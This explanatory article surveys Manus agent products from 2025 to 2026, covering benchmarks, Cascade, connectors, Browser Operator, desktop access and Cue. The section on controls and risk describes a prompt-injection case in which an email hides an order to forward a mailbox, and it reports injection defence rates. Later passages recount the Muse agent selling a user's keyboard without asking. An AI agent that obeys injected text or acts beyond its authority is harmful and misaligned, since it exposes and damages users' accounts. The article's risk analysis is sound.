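In 2025 the result somewhat supported Xiao's belief in the well-made "shell". Manus had done most of its work in June, before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out, and still finished slightly ahead of both. Those models ran in general-purpose software that the researchers supplied, while Manus used its own software.

By 2026 the model makers had moved well ahead of Manus. Fable 5.2 completes 99 of the projects, and the best Manus on the July leaderboard completes seven. Part of the gap comes from better test conditions. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety used the model makers' own coding agents and gave them over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor where needed and the separate critic. It allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whereas no agent in the original study had spent more than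 $30. But Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, apart from the budget, so the model clearly matters a lot. Manus can also benefit by using the newer models. Its July 2026 entry doesn't show how Manus 2.0 would do.

Even a very high score would leave part of a freelancer's job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Someone has already worked out with the client what to make, which in practice can be much of the work.

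### Manus 1.6 and the Cascade engine

Two months after 1.5, on 15 December 2025, the company released Manus 1.6 with a stronger agent called Max. In *Introducing Manus 1.6*, Manus claimed that Max finished more tasks on the first attempt and was particularly good with spreadsheets. Wide Research now used Max for every subagent. Users could also build mobile apps. In a new Design View, they could click on part of an image to change it, correct text in an image, or combine several images.

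The evidence for Max was a little better than for 1.5. The company reported that user satisfaction rose by more than 19.2% in double-blind testing, in which neither the users nor the people running the test knew which version had done the work. This prevents users from preferring a version because it is new. However, the company did not disclose the number of users, the tasks, or the version it compared Max with. On the Remote Labor Index, Max completed only one more project than Manus 1.5 did. Both results can be true, since most users ask for easier work than the index's projects, which include a 3D model of an engagement ring.

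Manus next rebuilt its engine for Manus 2.0, released on 28 September 2026, four weeks after the company separated from Meta. According to *Manus这次，直接冲着"人"去了*, by the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 (2026), the new engine, Cascade, starts a project with as little as possible and brings in specialised abilities, such as those for video, automation or web pages, only when the work needs them. A user who wants a summary of a report therefore doesn't pay for instructions on editing film.

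This seems to depart from the July 2025 design, which kept the list of tools fixed to protect the cache. The two are compatible if Cascade adds new abilities at the end of the context, but the article does not explain how Cascade adds them.

By the company's figures, Cascade uses 23.2% fewer tokens than the previous system, takes 28.2% less time and costs 32% less to run. The cost has fallen further than the tokens, which means that each token has also become cheaper, by about 11%:

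$$\frac{1 - 0.32}{1 - 0.232} \approx 0.885$$

Loading fewer instructions can explain the first saving but not the second, unless the tokens removed were unusually expensive. Better caching, cheaper models or cheaper virtual machines could all have contributed. None of the three figures measures quality. An agent can save tokens by skipping a round of testing, so without a success rate for the same tasks, readers can't tell how much of the saving is real efficiency.

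Manus 2.0 also expanded the tools for building software. The desktop app became Manus Studio, where users can edit what the agent has made, including documents, web pages and code. It has a timeline for videos of up to a minute and a game workspace where users can select and change characters or scenery. Multiplayer games need a server that is always on, so users can rent a permanent cloud computer to run them. Xiao explained the interest in video and games by comparing Manus to a computer seller. People may buy a computer mainly for work, he said, but one that couldn't play videos or games would be rather boring.

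## Connectors and Browser Operator: acting in the user's own accounts

Wide Research and Manus 1.5 needed little from the user beyond a request. But much office work requires logging in to mailboxes, calendars and paid databases, and the company had promised in the June plan to bring Manus to them. Between September and December 2025, it introduced two ways for Manus to reach these accounts. Connectors link Manus to one service at a time, with the user's permission, and Browser Operator works in the browser where the user is already logged in.

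### Three routes to an outside service

Until then Manus had reached websites through the cloud browser on its virtual machine. That browser starts without any of the user's logins, so it can read public pages but not subscriber-only articles. If Manus tries to log in from there, the login comes from an unfamiliar computer, and the site may respond with a security warning or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

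A connector lets Manus use a service without going through its web page. The user chooses a service such as Gmail, signs in and approves a set of permissions. Under the OAuth 2.0 standard, the service then issues Manus a token, a digital key that allows only the approved kinds of access, so Manus never handles the password. The connection uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. The model can then choose to search mail or create a calendar entry as it would any other action.

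Manus' *MCP Connectors* describes a job that uses two connectors. A user asks Manus to add the events from a plan in Notion, an app for shared notes and databases, to a calendar. Manus reads the plan, writes a description of each event, creates the entries in Google Calendar and then notes in the Notion document that it has scheduled them. According to the company's guide to the Notion connector, users choose exactly which pages and databases Manus may open.

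The third route is the browser on the user's own computer. It can reach any service the user is logged in to, including those without a connector, but it has no equivalent of that page-by-page choice.

AlternativeTo's *News tagged task-automation* dates the first connectors to 15 September 2025. The later dates below come from Manus's list of releases.

| Date in 2025 | Release | What Manus can do with it |
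|---|---|---|
| 15 September | Connectors | Answer Gmail messages, schedule meetings in Google Calendar |
| 31 October | Slack | Join a team's chat when someone tags it, and book meetings from there |
| 11 November | Stripe | Set up payments and analyse revenue |
| 11 November | Notion | Read from and write to databases |
| 18 November | Browser Operator | Work on sites where the user is logged in |
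| 19 November | Microsoft collaboration | Do research and summarise documents inside Microsoft 365 |
| 8 December | Google Drive | Find documents and use them in a task |

Manus 1.5 launched without card payments, which were later added through Stripe, a payments company. In Slack, a workplace messaging app, once somebody tags Manus in a thread, everyone in that thread becomes a collaborator and can give it instructions, according to Manus' *Slack integration*. People who join later need the session owner's approval. When the company brought connectors to shared projects in December, each member had to connect their own accounts, TestingCatalog reported.

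Under the Microsoft arrangement, the employer is in charge. Manus was among the first partners for Agent 365, software that a company's IT department uses to manage AI agents and limit what they can reach. Administrators set it up before any employee can switch Manus on. Manus also creates and edits PowerPoint files on Microsoft's cloud PCs, according to Neowin's *Microsoft announces a new version of Windows 365 Cloud PCs*.

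Manus added more connectors in 2026, including three for Instagram and Meta's advertising tools on one day in March, while Meta owned the company. Since May, Manus has also suggested a connector when a task needs one, enabling it only after the user approves. This helps a little with the June 2025 problem of people not knowing what to ask for, because they no longer have to know which connector a request requires.

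### One task in the user's browser

The company's documentation for Browser Operator gives the example of an analyst who wants to compare 20 competitors using paid subscriptions to Crunchbase and PitchBook, two databases of companies and investors. After installing the extension, the analyst logs in to both sites as usual, opens the list of connectors in Manus and switches on "My Browser". The request should name the subscriptions, because if it only asks for research on 20 companies, Manus may stay in the cloud browser and never open either site.

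Manus then asks for permission to take control, and the analyst clicks "Authorize". A new tab opens in a group named after the task. Manus searches for the first company, reads the page, copies what it needs and moves on, while the analyst watches. The analyst can click into the tab to take over, for instance to correct a search, or close it to stop the task. At the end, Manus returns a comparison table.

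The analyst can also start the task from a phone, as long as their home or office computer is on and online.

The extension began as a beta for paying users on 18 November 2025, and the company opened it to everyone on 22 November. The company recommended Chrome and Edge, and warned that dragging and dropping or filling in multi-step forms might not work perfectly. Bookings, expense claims and job applications often require such forms. Reading and collecting information was the safer use at launch, and most of the company's examples are of that kind.

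### Why websites accept it

Websites judge visitors partly by their network address, their browser and whether they already have an open session. All three are familiar to the website when the browser runs on the user's own computer. In the launch post, Manus argued that the local browser therefore avoids CAPTCHAs, suspicious-login warnings and expired sessions, "because the activity is viewed as legitimate". Manus also writes on its product page that security systems "view the activity as genuine".

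The analyst has paid for PitchBook and asked for those pages, and may reasonably see little difference between clicking through them and having software do it. But the checks exist partly to distinguish people from programs, and the company is advertising that they don't stop this program. Many providers of subscription databases forbid automated collection, but they can't easily enforce that rule against an agent that looks like a subscriber. If they do notice something odd, the subscriber risks losing the account. A shop or a bank would have similar trouble telling a customer's order from an agent's mistake.

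In its documentation, Manus acknowledges that users may still need to step in on sites with aggressive anti-bot measures.

Some platforms object to agents altogether. Amazon blocked the shopping function of Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, calling it an unauthorised AI agent with continuing access, according to 虎嗅网's *Muse狂飙，龙虾退潮* (2026). The article suggests that the motive was commercial, since an agent that shops for people ignores Amazon's recommendations and advertisements, and reports that the big Chinese platforms also block agents that try to work across their apps. Muse runs on its own machine in the cloud, which probably made it easier to identify. An agent in the customer's own browser would be harder to identify, so a platform trying to block it might have to add checks that also inconvenience human customers.

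### The controls and the risk

The company promised users control through authorisation, a log of every action, and a tab they can close at any moment. It also said Manus does not store or transmit login credentials.

Each of these helps less than it first appears to. The user authorises a task before Manus opens the pages, so nobody yet knows what they contain or what Manus will do in response. A log shows that an email was sent but doesn't let the user recall it. Closing the tab works only if the user is watching, and the company also recommends starting tasks from a phone while away from the computer. An agent inside a logged-in browser can also read the user's mail without having their credentials.

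According to its Chrome Web Store listing, *Manus Browser Operator*, the agent works only in the tab assigned to it, and the extension handles web history, user activity and website content. In *Manus Rubra*, the security firm Mindgard (2025) warned that the extension has access to every site and login in the browser, and that consent lasts for the whole conversation. The post includes no reply from Manus.

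Broad access is most dangerous when combined with prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in a web page, message or file for instructions from its user. Suppose a user asks for draft replies to the day's emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest of the mailbox to a stranger. Because the agent is allowed to read and send mail, its permissions don't prevent it from doing so.

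How much an attacker could gain depends on the route. A hijacked cloud browser with no logins exposes little beyond the task itself. Connectors expose the services the user has linked. The local browser could expose every account open in it.

Neither the launch post nor the documentation for Browser Operator mentions prompt injection. Both advise users to review sensitive sites before authorising a task, which doesn't help much against injected text that users cannot see.

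Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) covers a rival extension that also uses existing logins. To measure how vulnerable its models are to prompt injection, Anthropic attacks them with injections written by professional testers and counts the share that succeed among those that reach the model. With no added safeguards, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5.

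Anthropic then adds two layers. Detectors scan what the model is about to read and warn it of a likely attack. A separate classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. With both in place, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic rates as low severity.

Anthropic's strongest safeguards from November 2025, the month Manus released its Browser Operator extension, cut the attacks' success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The attacks in this test are stronger than those Anthropic was using then, so the comparison is harsh, but it suggests that browser agents went on sale before anyone had a good defence.

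These rates come from Anthropic's tests of its own product. They are shares of attacks, so they don't show how likely a user is to face an attack in a normal week of browsing. Buyers can still use them for comparison. Anthropic's design checks each action, while Browser Operator's launch controls relied on one approval at the start. Manus uses Claude for some of its work and may benefit from the model's improved resistance, but it would need its own versions of the detectors and the classifier, which are part of Anthropic's product.

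### Reception

The first users liked that Browser Operator was an extension. On Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, one commenter praised Manus for this choice when competitors were asking people to switch to a new AI browser. Others wondered how many credits the extension would use, whether it would remember things between tabs, and whether it could find the cheapest gaming laptop and order it on Amazon.

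The Chrome store listing showed 80,000 users after the update of 1 December 2025, and an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from only 22 people. TestingCatalog's *Manus AI launches Browser Operator extension* mentions approval from "industry experts and early testers" but names none of them. This shows interest in the idea, but it's very little evidence of how often the extension finishes a task, and none of it comes from a controlled test.

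### From "general" to "personal"

Manus launched as a general agent, but the company began to describe it differently as it moved into people's accounts. In the announcement with Microsoft on 19 November 2025, the company called it a "personal AI assistant", and co-founder Tao Zhang spoke of its "personal AI experience". A month later, Amazon's press release again described it as a "general purpose" agent. In February 2026, the company announced Manus on the messaging app Telegram under the title "Your Personal Agent, Everywhere You Are". After separating from Meta, the company said on 1 September that it would keep "advancing general AI agents".

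字母榜 sees some wavering in the shifts between the labels "general" and "personal". It takes "general" to mean range and "personal" to mean staying with the same user over time. The two are more compatible than the changes of label suggest, because a truly general agent would eventually need access to its user's mail, files and subscriptions. Making the agent personal does add risk, since it then holds more information about one user that could leak.

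My Computer, released on 16 March 2026, extended Manus from the browser to the whole machine. *Meta’s Manus drops desktop AI* (Poddar, 2026) reports that the desktop app lets Manus read, edit and organise the user's files and operate programs. Its controls are similar to Browser Operator's. Users can approve an action once or give standing approval for actions they trust, according to GMT8 Press' *Meta Expands AI Push With Manus Desktop App Amid Agent Boom*, which also notes experts' worries about privacy and unintended actions. Standing approval saves the user many clicks but removes the approval step, when they might notice that something is wrong.

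Before Manus 2.0 came out in September, a scheduled task could start only at a set time. Constantin (2026) reported in *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* that a new email, a Slack message or a change in Notion can now start one. This is useful for sorting invoices as they arrive, but it also means that an outsider's message can start the agent and supply the text it reads, possibly with no user at the screen.

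### Cue: agents with their own identity

On the same day, 28 September 2026, the company released Cue, a separate app that takes a different approach to access by giving each agent its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. An agent can email people, take the user's calls and leave a summary, and pay for things within a budget the user sets. Several agents can share a group chat with people and hand work to one another. In the company's example, one agent researches venues for an event in New York, another makes a shortlist and a third prepares the slides. Unlike Wide Research's subagents, these agents have names and lasting jobs. Cue launched outside China, by invitation.

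Xiao explained the thinking the next day in a long post on Jike, a Chinese social network, which Bianews quotes. He wrote that a "thing" with a phone number, an email address, a means of payment, a computer and enough "intelligence" might perhaps be called a "person". If it really is a person, he wrote, the "shell" on top should change a good deal, and he asked whether there should be a group chat with many people and bots.

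Xiao himself used the quotation marks and the "perhaps". Four of his five criteria are things a company can issue, and they describe how a person comes across to a stranger by phone or email. He doesn't argue that such an agent has feelings, rights or legal responsibility. His follow-up question is about app design, and he was already defending the word "shell" in January 2024.

As product design, the suggestion is one way to address a problem with Browser Operator, which acts under the user's identity and so can go wherever the user can and make mistakes in the user's name. If an agent had its own address and wallet, its activity would be recorded separately. The other party would have a chance of knowing who it is dealing with, and the user could cap the agent's spending or close its account without losing their own.

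钛媒体's *Cue一周实测*, a one-week test published on 19 October 2026, describes the drawback of this approach. It compares Cue with Qwen Go!, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba that acts through the user's existing accounts. Alibaba owns the shopping site Taobao, so Qwen Go! can claim a refund there when a price drops, whereas Cue's agents first have to get outside services to accept them. In the test, email worked well, and the replies needed almost no correction. The phone and the wallet both required international accounts, and the testers, working in China, couldn't get either to work. They say Cue may do better in the countries it was made for.

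The testers were also disappointed with the agents' teamwork, for reasons unrelated to location. In the group chat, they often could not tell which agent was answering which, and instructions they gave one agent privately did not always reach the others. Cue's publicity plan was not noticeably better than those from two Chinese competitors. Cue also missed a scheduling conflict the testers had planted, and learned to spot such conflicts only after repeated reminders. 字母榜 had already wondered whether users who just want something done would enjoy managing a team of bots.

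A separate identity also does not improve an agent's judgement. 钛媒体's *刚和扎克伯格“分手”，Manus就成了Meta的大麻烦* praises Cue's concept but doubts whether agents are clever enough for such powers. It recounts a video creator's complaint that Muse, without asking, tried to sell his second-hand keyboard at a steep discount and arranged for a buyer to collect it. A spending limit like Cue's would not have prevented that, since the agent was selling. The separation also depends on the user maintaining it. An agent that manages someone's appointments has to see their mail and calendar, and a message that deceives the agent can then expose the user's affairs as well as its own.
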